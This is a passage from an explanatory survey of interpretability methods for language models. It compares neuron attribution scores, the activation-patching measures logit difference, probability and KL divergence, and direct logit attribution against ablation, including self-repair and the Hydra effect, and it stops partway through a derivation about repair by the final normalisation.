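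To see how the answer's probability and log-probability change between the bottom and the top of the model, Yu and Ananiadou drew a straight line from the vector that enters the first layer at the last position to the vector that leaves the last layer. They computed both values at 61 evenly spaced points on the line, numbered 0 to 60. Averaged over the Llama-7B sentences, the log-probability rises roughly linearly from point 0 to point 40 and more slowly after that. The probability rises mostly between points 40 and 60, also roughly linearly.

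A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the log-probability rises evenly as the probability goes from 0.003% (a blind guess among 32,000 tokens) to 21.5%, the probability is still only 0.26% at the halfway point. The first half of the path therefore accounts for half of the gain in log-probability but about 1% of the gain in probability.

The straight line simplifies what the model does. The real running vector changes direction from layer to layer, and point 40 does not correspond to any particular layer. The curves still suggest that log-probability increase is also biased, since its flatter slope near the end makes it score the last layers too low. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge this. They suggest that neurons in the last layers carry so much information about the answer that they still score high enough to be identified, and they leave a correction to later work.

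### Adding up the scores

Log-probability increases add exactly across successive layers, but the increases for neurons within a layer may not sum to the layer's increase, because each is measured from the same x. The totals for Llama-7B's feed-forward layers, in nats, show how close the summed neuron scores come to the layer scores.

| Kind of answer | Sum over layers | Sum over all neurons | Sum over neurons with positive scores | Sum over the top 100 neurons |
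|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.74 | 2.5 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Capital | 4.30 | 5.1 | 77.6 | 6.3 |
| Country | 2.90 | 3.6 | 69.8 | 5.5 |
| Colour | 4.02 | 4.9 | 90.6 | 6.1 |
| Number | 5.60 | 6.5 | 71.6 | 6.6 |
| Month | 3.05 | 2.8 | 69.1 | 7.0 |

For five of the six kinds, the neurons' scores add up to 16% to 44% more than the layers' scores. Diminishing returns can produce such an excess. In the four-token example, half of the vector [3, 1, 1, 1] scores 0.95, so two neurons that each supply half would total 1.90, while the whole vector scores 1.81. Neurons that oppose each other have the reverse effect. The vector [6, 2, 2, 2] scores 3.00 and its negative scores -3.97, so they total -0.97 even though the vectors cancel out.

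These errors are small compared with the positive and negative scores that cancel. For language questions, the positive scores add up to 77.4 and the negative ones to about -75, leaving a total of 2.5. In GPT2-large, the positive scores for the same kind of question add up to 70.1, but the total over all feed-forward neurons is 0.0, so expressing a neuron's contribution as a share of the total would be meaningless.

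Yu and Ananiadou observe that the scores of the top 100 feed-forward neurons add up to about as much as the scores of all of them. The two sums are nearly equal for numbers (6.6 against 6.5), but for languages the top 100 have two and a half times the total. Even where the sums match, the other neurons contribute substantially. For languages, the top 100 hold only about 8% of the positive scores, and the negative scores slightly outweigh the rest of the positive ones.

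The cancellation also matters for interpreting their most striking removal test. For each sentence, they zeroed the top 200 attention neurons (columns of a head's output matrix, which they treat like feed-forward neurons) and the top 100 feed-forward neurons. The answer's average probability fell by 99.6% in Llama-7B and 99.2% in GPT2-large. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. They conclude that a few hundred neurons are enough to change a prediction, which could make it easier to edit a model's knowledge.

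That conclusion holds, but it does not show that these 300 neurons alone store the fact. Random removal takes away similar amounts of positive and negative contribution, so their balance barely changes, whereas removing only the helpful neurons leaves all the opposing ones in place. The next 100 feed-forward neurons in the ranking have a combined score of 1.8 nats for language questions. If the scores added exactly and the outputs of later layers did not change, removing those neurons instead of the top 100 would still cut the answer's probability by about five sixths.

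### Related and unrelated knowledge

If the components that score highest for one kind of knowledge are specific to it, removing them should leave other kinds intact. Yu and Ananiadou tested this by scoring every attention head by log-probability increase. For each of six kinds of answer, they zeroed the top 1% of heads (7 in GPT2-large and 10 in Llama-7B) and measured the damage to all six kinds.

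In Llama-7B, the heads chosen for one kind of answer lowered the probability of such answers by 48% on average, and that of unrelated answers by 9%. In GPT2-large, the figures were 53% and 10%. Colours and months, for instance, depend on largely different heads than countries do.

The heads chosen for languages, capitals and countries overlap much more. When the heads chosen for one of these three were removed in Llama-7B, the probability of the other two fell by 49% on average, as much as each kind of answer falls when its own heads are removed. A single head in layer 23 ranks first for all three. These heads therefore seem to handle something broader than one kind of answer, perhaps geography in general, and the score cannot separate the parts of that broader function. The contrast with unrelated answers still shows that the removals did not simply break the model.

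### Query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou score query neurons by how strongly they activate the value neurons. A feed-forward neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of k · x, where k is the neuron's fixed input vector. Since x is a sum of earlier outputs, k · x splits into one term for each of them. An earlier neuron helps activate the value neuron if its output vector u gives a large k · u, so they use k · u as the query neuron's score. They assume that the nonlinear function usually preserves the order of these terms.

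This second score identifies earlier parts of the model. Middle and upper-middle attention layers do the most to activate the feed-forward value neurons, while the attention value neurons depend mainly on feed-forward neurons in the lower and middle layers. Zeroing 1,000 such feed-forward query neurons per sentence lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

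Few query neurons are visibly related to the answer. A typical value neuron in GPT2-large promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries, whereas a query neuron in its first layer promotes "Lion", "Bull", "Liver" and "riot". Query neurons also vary more from sentence to sentence, so a list of them drawn up for one question is of little use for the next. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that were in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences about one kind of answer. For languages, Llama-7B had 13 such value neurons and one such query neuron.

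*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied both scores to questions that require two facts, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from. In GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters, removing the top 100 query neurons from layer 16 reduced performance by 46.2%, and removing the top 100 from layer 18 reduced it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while other value neurons hardly changed. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than a fall in accuracy, because it shows that value neurons become inactive when the query neurons thought to activate them are removed. *ACE* uses the two scores to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact.

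### Limits of the comparison

Every result in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation might have ranked the scores differently.

Some scores are also tested partly on the same quantity they use to select neurons. Log-probability increase, for example, selects neurons that raise the log-probability, which is one of the three measures of success. This probably doesn't explain why it does best, since it also leads on reciprocal rank and on probability, where probability increase should have the advantage. More seriously, all three measures cover only the correct token, so removing a neuron that the model needs for every prediction would also count as a success. Unlike the head experiment, the comparison of the eight scores has no control for this.

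The answers in the chosen sentences have an average probability of 7% or 21%, far below the range near 100% where log-probability saturates. The results therefore give little indication of how the scores would compare on answers the model is almost sure of.

All eight scores need only one ordinary run of the model. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare them with patching or gradients, which they name as a limitation.

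### Comparisons with patching and gradients

Wang, Hu and Jiang (*From Heads to Neurons*, 2026) made the missing comparison on two models that answer questions about images. They masked the top 1% of feed-forward neurons ranked by each method, a much larger intervention than removing ten, and measured the relative fall in accuracy.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.85% | 2.45% |
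| Average activation | 6.82% | 22.05% |
| Direct logit attribution | 7.40% | 9.80% |
| Log-probability increase | 16.50% | 19.40% |
| Activation patching of neuron groups | 18.00% | 20.05% |
| Gradient-based ranking (QRNCA) | 20.80% | 24.50% |
| HONES | 27.30% | 36.50% |

Log-probability increase performs nearly as well as patching with a fraction of the computation, but the gradient method does better on both models. Masking neurons as a test favors gradients and patching because both measures include a neuron's influence on later components, which masking also disrupts.

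Wang, Hu and Jiang propose HONES, which first finds the attention heads that matter most for the task by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. It then repeats this replacement for each important head and measures how far every neuron's direct contribution to the answer falls, so neurons that depend on the important heads get high scores. Without the intervention on the heads, the method causes drops of only 10.2% and 11.0%, so most of its advantage comes from that step. The figures do not measure how much of the damage is specific to answering questions about images.

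The second row conflicts with Yu and Ananiadou's finding about activation size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the neurons with the highest average activation matter more than those with the highest log-probability increase. The ranking by average activation pools many examples of one task, whereas Yu and Ananiadou picked neurons separately for each sentence. Pooling may favour neurons that matter for nearly every input.

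A much larger experiment again finds activation size uninformative. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. Their score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and ignores the sign. Activation times gradient is an estimate of what would happen if the activation were zero, as *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives for the probability:

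m × (slope of p with respect to m) ≈ p with the neuron active - p with its activation at zero

The estimate covers all neurons after one forward and one backward pass, while zeroing them one by one takes a separate run for each.

Shilov and colleagues used each score to select five neurons per layer on a million prompts, then grouped neurons that were often selected together under the same score. They tested the groups on about 852,000 prompts. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing it changed the output distribution substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7), and keeping it while removing nearly all other feed-forward neurons in the same layers preserved the distribution (at most 0.2). Removing those layers' neurons without keeping the group also had to make a substantial difference.

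Activation times gradient explained 9.94% of the prompts when the gradient was that of the top token's log-probability, and 8.74% when it was that of the gap between the two leading tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient alone explained 6.31%. Activation size explained 2.72%, or 2.74% when multiplied by the vector norm. Both size-based scores did no better than chance, since groups with randomly exchanged members explained 2.91%. The comparison did not include log-probability increase, but it confirms on a newer model that a neuron's activation size means little without its effect on the prediction.

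### NEAT's contrary ranking

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons that represent a whole concept instead of the answer to one question. They averaged GPT2-large's final internal vectors over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and fed the average back into the model as input. They then switched off each feed-forward neuron in turn and added up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. Averaging let them test each neuron once instead of once per sentence.

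They compared this method with seven other scores by removing the top ten neurons and asking the model for the last word of ten hateful sentences.

| Score | Average probability of the last word | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT's concept score | 0.000005 | -12.2 |
| Fall in log-probability when the neuron is removed | 0.100 | -10.9 |
| Activation size | 0.007 | -5.2 |
| Activation over rank | 0.007 | -5.2 |
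| Activation times norm | 0.396 | -1.1 |
| Probability increase | 0.853 | -0.19 |
| The neuron's own log-probability | 0.853 | -0.19 |
| Vector norm | 0.987 | -0.01 |

The second row is meant to represent Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability increase, but Kavuri and colleagues changed the score. They removed the neuron and measured the effect on the model's top prediction, whereas the original score adds the neuron's output to the running vector. The table therefore does not show that NEAT beats the original score.

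The gap between the first two rows may also come from a single sentence. An average probability of 0.100 and an average log-probability of -10.9 are what one would expect if the removal had failed completely on one sentence and succeeded on the other nine. Activation size was nearly useless in Yu and Ananiadou's test, but here it does much better than probability increase. This is weak evidence against the earlier ranking, because there were only ten sentences and the model was almost certain to predict the last word.

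It is also unclear whether NEAT's ten neurons have much to do with hate speech. Removing them pushed the correct word down to roughly 15,000th place among some 50,000 tokens, but a badly damaged model would do that with any sentence, and the test included no ordinary sentences for comparison. Kavuri and colleagues argue that neurons chosen on one sentence transfer poorly to others, but their own figures for the removal score suggest the opposite. Neurons chosen on one sentence reduced the probability of the last word to about 0.0000005 in both that sentence and a second one.

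### High scores without a visible link to the answer

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) later extended log-probability increase to neurons in the feed-forward blocks of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many such blocks. The second paper multiplies each neuron's output by the router's weight for its block and otherwise keeps the formula.

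A high score does not show how a neuron helps. In a case study, Yang and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" and removed 27 neurons whose vectors promote the correct word. Accuracy over 1,000 samples dropped to 3.2%. When they instead removed 27 neurons that had high scores but no recognisable connection to the answer, accuracy was 59.4%. This is only one prompt, but the second group may have scored highly because it suppresses competing words, which other neurons may be able to do in its place.

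## Patching results under logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Activation patching also depends on a choice of measure, because after copying a component's output from one prompt into another, a researcher has to express the change in the model's answer as a single number. The effect of that choice is easiest to check on a task whose important components are already known, such as indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

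### The name-completion task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its place in the layer, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. Working back from the output, they used path patching to replace each head's direct influence on the logits with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They measured how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" changed, then searched in the same way for earlier heads that influence the ones they had found. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Four classes are important for comparing measures:

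- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) bring this information to the last position and turn the name mover heads away from "John". The S stands for the subject of the sentence.
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the remaining name into the prediction.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they take information from, so they work against the right answer.

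Previous token heads and induction heads give the model a second way to detect the repetition, and backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues speculate that the two harmful heads lower the model's confidence, which would reduce its loss when its prediction is wrong.

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures are compatible if some other token often ranks above both names, since the logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John".

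### Two corruptions and three measures

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used this task to test how much patching results depend on the method. They copied one head's clean output into a corrupted run (denoising) and compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. Token replacement changes the second "John" to "Mary", which gives a normal sentence with the answer "John". Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to the vector of the second "John", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors.

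They scored each patch by three measures:

- Probability: P(Mary) in the patched run - P(Mary) in the corrupted run
- Logit difference: (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted), so 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery
- KL divergence: KL(clean, corrupted) - KL(clean, patched)

They averaged the scores over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. In a second experiment, they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" unchanged.

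| Corruption | Measure | Heads scored as helpful | Heads scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced by "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
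| | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names replaced by unrelated names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise on first two names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the measures agree on every head except 11.10. The choice of which words to corrupt affects the results more than the choice of measure. Under logit difference, patching detects three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one name mover when the second "John" is replaced, and all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads when the first two names are replaced. The results differ because each corruption removes different information, and patching detects only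 the heads that carry the removed information.

Noise makes head 0.10 wrongly appear harmful under both probability and KL divergence. This duplicate token head helps with the task, but it sits in the first layer and receives the noisy vector directly, which largely destroys its usual attention pattern. The noise also disturbs later heads. On clean sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on "Mary". Token replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the two names, whereas noise splits the attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean signal recovers the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on the scale above) but only half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement wherever a suitable second prompt exists.

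### The probability floor

Head 11.10 isn't detected as harmful under the probability metric because the probability of "Mary" has little room to fall. After token replacement, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. A patch can at worst reduce this to zero, so no head can score below -0.03. The threshold for a harmful head is two standard deviations below the mean of the heads' scores, which is 0.003 - 2 × 0.015 = -0.027. Head 11.10 scores -0.022, so it isn't detected even though its clean output cuts the probability of "Mary" from about 3% to about 0.8%. To be detected, a head must cut the probability to about 0.3%, as head 10.7 does.

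Noise on the second "John" leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13. This gives it more room to fall, and probability detects both harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda also replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob", then "Carol", which reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Probability then detects neither harmful head, while logit difference still detects both.

The floor is a problem for denoising in particular. In noising, the model runs on the clean prompt, where "Mary" has a probability of about 0.48, and removing a harmful head's clean output would raise that probability. Zhang and Nanda did not test noising.

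KL divergence has no such floor, because it contains the logarithm of the probability of "Mary" in the patched run, and that logarithm can fall without limit. It still detected neither harmful head when the first two names changed, and the study does not explain why.

### Three other tasks

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With token replacement, probability detected two heads, KL divergence three and logit difference seven. All three measures found heads 3.0 and 3.6, which usually had the largest effects and which earlier research had identified as moving the argument name to the output. The measures differed on the weaker heads, and this test can't show whether all the extra heads belong to the mechanism.

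Logit difference did not always reveal the most harmful heads. In another task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 45. With token replacement, head 10.7 counted as harmful under KL divergence, but no heads did under logit difference. With noise, head 6.1 counted as harmful under logit difference but helpful under probability and KL divergence.

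The "logit difference" in this task was the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier ones. This definition weakens the measure's main advantage. For example, 54 two-digit numbers are greater than 45, and only 45 are smaller. A head that adds 1 to the logit of every two-digit number would therefore raise the score by 9, even though it doesn't favour later years over earlier ones.

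Relative changes in probability can exaggerate a patch's effect, which is the opposite of the problem caused by the floor. For arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues divided the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. If that probability is 0.0001, a patch that raises it to 0.001 scores 9, and one that raises it to 0.01 scores 99. Zhang and Nanda found that, under token replacement, this small divisor produces a much sharper peak at a few layers than plain probability or logit difference does.

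### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

The measure can also change which words in a prompt appear important. In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise, used probability as the measure, and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this with 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple. They patched five adjacent feed-forward layers at a time at every token position, and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

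| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token is more important than the middle tokens under probability but less important under logit difference. GPT-J showed the same tendency.

The shape of the softmax could produce such a gap. Suppose only two answers are possible and the right one starts 6 logits behind. A patch that restores 3 logits raises the right answer's probability from 0.25% to 4.7%, and a patch that restores 6 raises it to 50%. The second patch's effect is twice as large when measured by logit difference, but about eleven times as large when measured by probability. Probability therefore exaggerates the lead of the position with the strongest effect.

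Patching several layers at once inflates the result further. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of patching adjacent layers with the sum of their separate effects. Like Meng and colleagues, they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability. The joint effect's peak was 1.40 times the sum's peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The softmax can't be the only cause, because joint peaks were typically at least 20% higher than summed ones across the combinations of measure and corruption, including those with logit difference. A joint patch may also stop corrupted information from passing between the patched layers, or the layers may have a combined effect that none has alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and treating a window's score as the effect of the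 whole window.

### The case for logit difference, and its false positives

Zhang and Nanda argue for logit difference with the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head makes the model more likely to output a name but does not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". Its measured effect is zero under logit difference, but positive under probability or the raw logit of "Mary".

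Heimersheim and Nanda share this preference and compare the measures in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in the probability of the right answer, after which probability and log-probability level off. The answer's rank changes only around layer 15, where it rises to second and then first. They advise including at least one measure that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, especially when searching for components. When testing a finished circuit, they expect all measures to agree.

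A patch that only damages the model can still score well on logit difference. Suppose that in the corrupted run "John" has a logit of 5, "Mary" has 2 and a hundred other tokens have 0, while in the clean run the logits of the two names are swapped. A patch that halves every logit in the corrupted run changes the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" from -3 to -1.5. This difference is +3 in the clean run, so the patch scores 25% recovery, even though the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 2.9% to 2.4%. KL divergence is also misleading here, but less so, because the divergence from the clean distribution shrinks by only 9%.

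Scoring the two answers separately shows how much each contributes to a change in the gap between them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports separate scores for the 2025 Gemma 3 family. In the 12-billion-parameter model, restoring part of one head's output raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129 nats and lowered that of the alternative by 0.028. About four fifths of the change in the gap therefore came from the original answer. Restoring five selected heads in the same model shifted the gap by 21.4%, against 2.1% for random heads. In the 4-billion-parameter model the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%, so restoring random heads also moved the gap considerably.

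The score also depends on the choice of wrong token. In the name task, the other name is the obvious choice, but many tasks have several plausible wrong answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that choose among ten levels of confidence, and subtracts the average logit of the nine other levels. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right option's logit with the average change over all four options of a multiple-choice question. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wrong answer, but it can obscure the effect of a component that lowers only the logit of the most likely wrong answer. Both studies also report how often a patch changes the top answer.

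### The cases for KL divergence and accuracy

KL divergence has an advantage when researchers test a whole circuit, because harmful heads make logit difference misleading. The 26-head circuit of Wang, Variengien and colleagues falls 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler version without the harmful heads comes within 0.1, so it appears more faithful despite leaving out heads that the model uses. The simpler version also omits the backup heads, so removing the harmful heads may not explain the whole improvement. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference.

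KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's penalises the circuit for departing from the model in either direction, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task. Researchers have not settled on either logit difference or KL divergence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites some studies that judge circuits by logit difference and others that use KL divergence.

Accuracy measures only whether the answer changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how far it can differ from a continuous measure. They patched GPT-2 small between sentences in which "John" and "Mary" swap places in the first clause, trying to make the model give the repeated name. They patched both whole components and single directions. Patching a direction replaces only the part of an internal vector that lies along it.

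| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | -8% | 0.0% |
| One optimised direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One optimised direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

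Patching the optimised direction in the feed-forward layer removes 46.7% of the logit difference but changes only one prediction in 24. The average logit difference is about 3.5, so the odds of the right name over the wrong one start at 33 to 1 and are still about 6.5 to 1 after patching. Makelov and colleagues argue that logit difference, a continuous measure, is better here because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three of this strength would together change it.

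Averages of continuous measures can also mislead. In the last row, the logit difference falls by more than 100% on average, yet fewer than half of the predictions change. Makelov and colleagues divide the fall on each sentence by that sentence's original logit difference, so a few sentences with a small original difference can dominate the average.

A large effect on a continuous measure also doesn't prove that the model normally uses what the researcher patched. The direction in the feed-forward layer combines two unrelated parts. One differs between the two sentences but cannot affect the layer's output, and the other could affect the output but is almost the same in both sentences. Patching their combination transfers the difference from the first part to the second and activates a pathway that normally does nothing. Patching the whole layer therefore has almost no effect, and the small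 effect it has is of the opposite sign. Measuring accuracy would have almost hidden this artificial effect, but it would equally hide a real component that supplies half of the answer's lead.

### Comparisons since 2025

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from 2024, mathematical word problems with and without an example of step-by-step reasoning. They copied attention heads' outputs from the run with the example into the run without it, just before the answer. They measured the effect by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, and by the logit of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. They treat the two as complementary, since the divergence covers the whole output distribution and the logit margin only compares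 the right answer with that alternative. Under both measures, patching a set of heads together moved the model towards its behaviour in the run with the example, while patching one head at a time had little effect.

*Weight Patching* (2026) ranked components by KL divergence and by how closely an internal vector matched a reference vector, and identified nearly the same heads and neurons with both measures. The paper bases this finding on a visual comparison of plots and does not quantify the overlap.

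Two measures can rank different heads highest even when those heads are in the same layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* compared its direct score with a causal score that does not use gradients. Most of the top ten heads under each score were in the upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The scores differ in more than their scale of measurement, since only the causal score accounts for nonlinear effects.

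Probability and log-probability can be interchangeable when a change is small enough. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measured the error of gradient-based estimates in Pythia-410M and found 40.9% under both measures and 38.9% under logit difference. The errors match under probability and log-probability because a small change in probability is p times the change in log-probability, where p is the probability itself, and this factor cancels when one divides the error by the true effect. This relationship holds only for small changes, so the agreement doesn't extend to large patches.

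Normalised logit difference remains the standard measure in patching, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, but some researchers add a probability measure because logits can mislead in other ways. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted one, which always lies between -1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. This difference partly avoids the problem that a single probability cannot fall below zero. After token replacement in the name task, "Mary" has a probability of 0.03 and "John" about 0.48, so the score starts near -0.45, and a harmful head can still lower it substantially by making "John" more likely.

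## Direct contribution against the effect of removal

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final logits, while ablation and patching measure its total effect. Removing a component deletes its direct contribution and also changes the input to later components that use its output, so one might expect removal to do at least as much damage as the direct score predicts.

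McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct contribution with the effect of removing it, for every attention and feed-forward layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They scored each layer by its direct effect at the last position on the logit of the model's top token, after subtracting the average logit. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on another prompt, and they did this with 15 different replacements. For most prompts and layers, removal did less damage than the direct score predicted, and the two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

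Early layers showed the opposite gap, with large total effects and almost no direct contribution. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives an example from a 12-layer model that he trained using the GPT-2 small design. He found 18 components, each a neuron or a single channel of an attention head, that were enough to produce the word "have" in one sentence. Only one of the 18 changed the prediction when he removed it from the intact model. It was an attention channel in the second layer, and "have" was not among the 999 tokens it promoted most. The channel fed a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which fed a neuron in the last layer that promoted "have" more than any other token. The model gave "have" a probability of only 33%, so a fairly small change may have been enough to alter the prediction.

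### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair is the best-known reason why removing a component does less damage than expected. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in the name-completion task, where backup heads copy the right name once the name mover heads are gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that these backup heads also copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed. In the name-completion task, they also start copying if they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers wrote to it. The name movers and backup heads therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally clear because they come first. McDougall and colleagues traced another part of the repair to heads that suppress names earlier heads have already promoted, and that have less to suppress when the name movers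 are gone.

McGrath and colleagues located the repair in Chinchilla 7B by computing every layer's direct contribution both in the intact model and after removing a single layer. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Several later feed-forward layers that lowered the top token's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the removal.

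Over the whole dataset, when an attention layer in the middle of the model was removed, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular for layer 23, where the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of the compensation for layer 23 came from feed-forward layers that lowered the answer's logit less after the removal. When earlier layers were removed, other attention layers contributed a much larger share.

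Wang, Variengien and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backup components. But dropout isn't necessary, because Chinchilla 7B self-repairs and its developers trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component and so have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

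### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed one head at a time on ordinary text. They define repair as

self-repair = change in the logit - change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

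One study replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text and measured the correct next token's logit across a million tokens of the model's training data. It ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For each head, it closely examined the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most.

When many of the heads in the later layers were removed, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss, and the amount of this repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M made substantial direct contributions that showed no clear relation to the effect of removing it. A fixed correction, such as dividing every removal score by 0.3 to undo a 70% repair, would therefore not recover the heads' direct contributions.

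Part of the repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal. The neurons involved in the repair vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

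### Repair by the final normalisation

Some repair happens without any response from later heads or neurons. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. If c is the head's output and r is the sum of everything else, the squared length changes from |r + c|² to |r|², a drop of 2 r·c + |c|², so the stream shrinks unless r points substantially against c.

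Let S be the divisor before removal and S' the divisor after it. Let L be the token's logit and D the head's direct contribution, computed with S. If the replacement output adds nothing to the token's logit, the new logit is

L' = (S / S') × (L - D)

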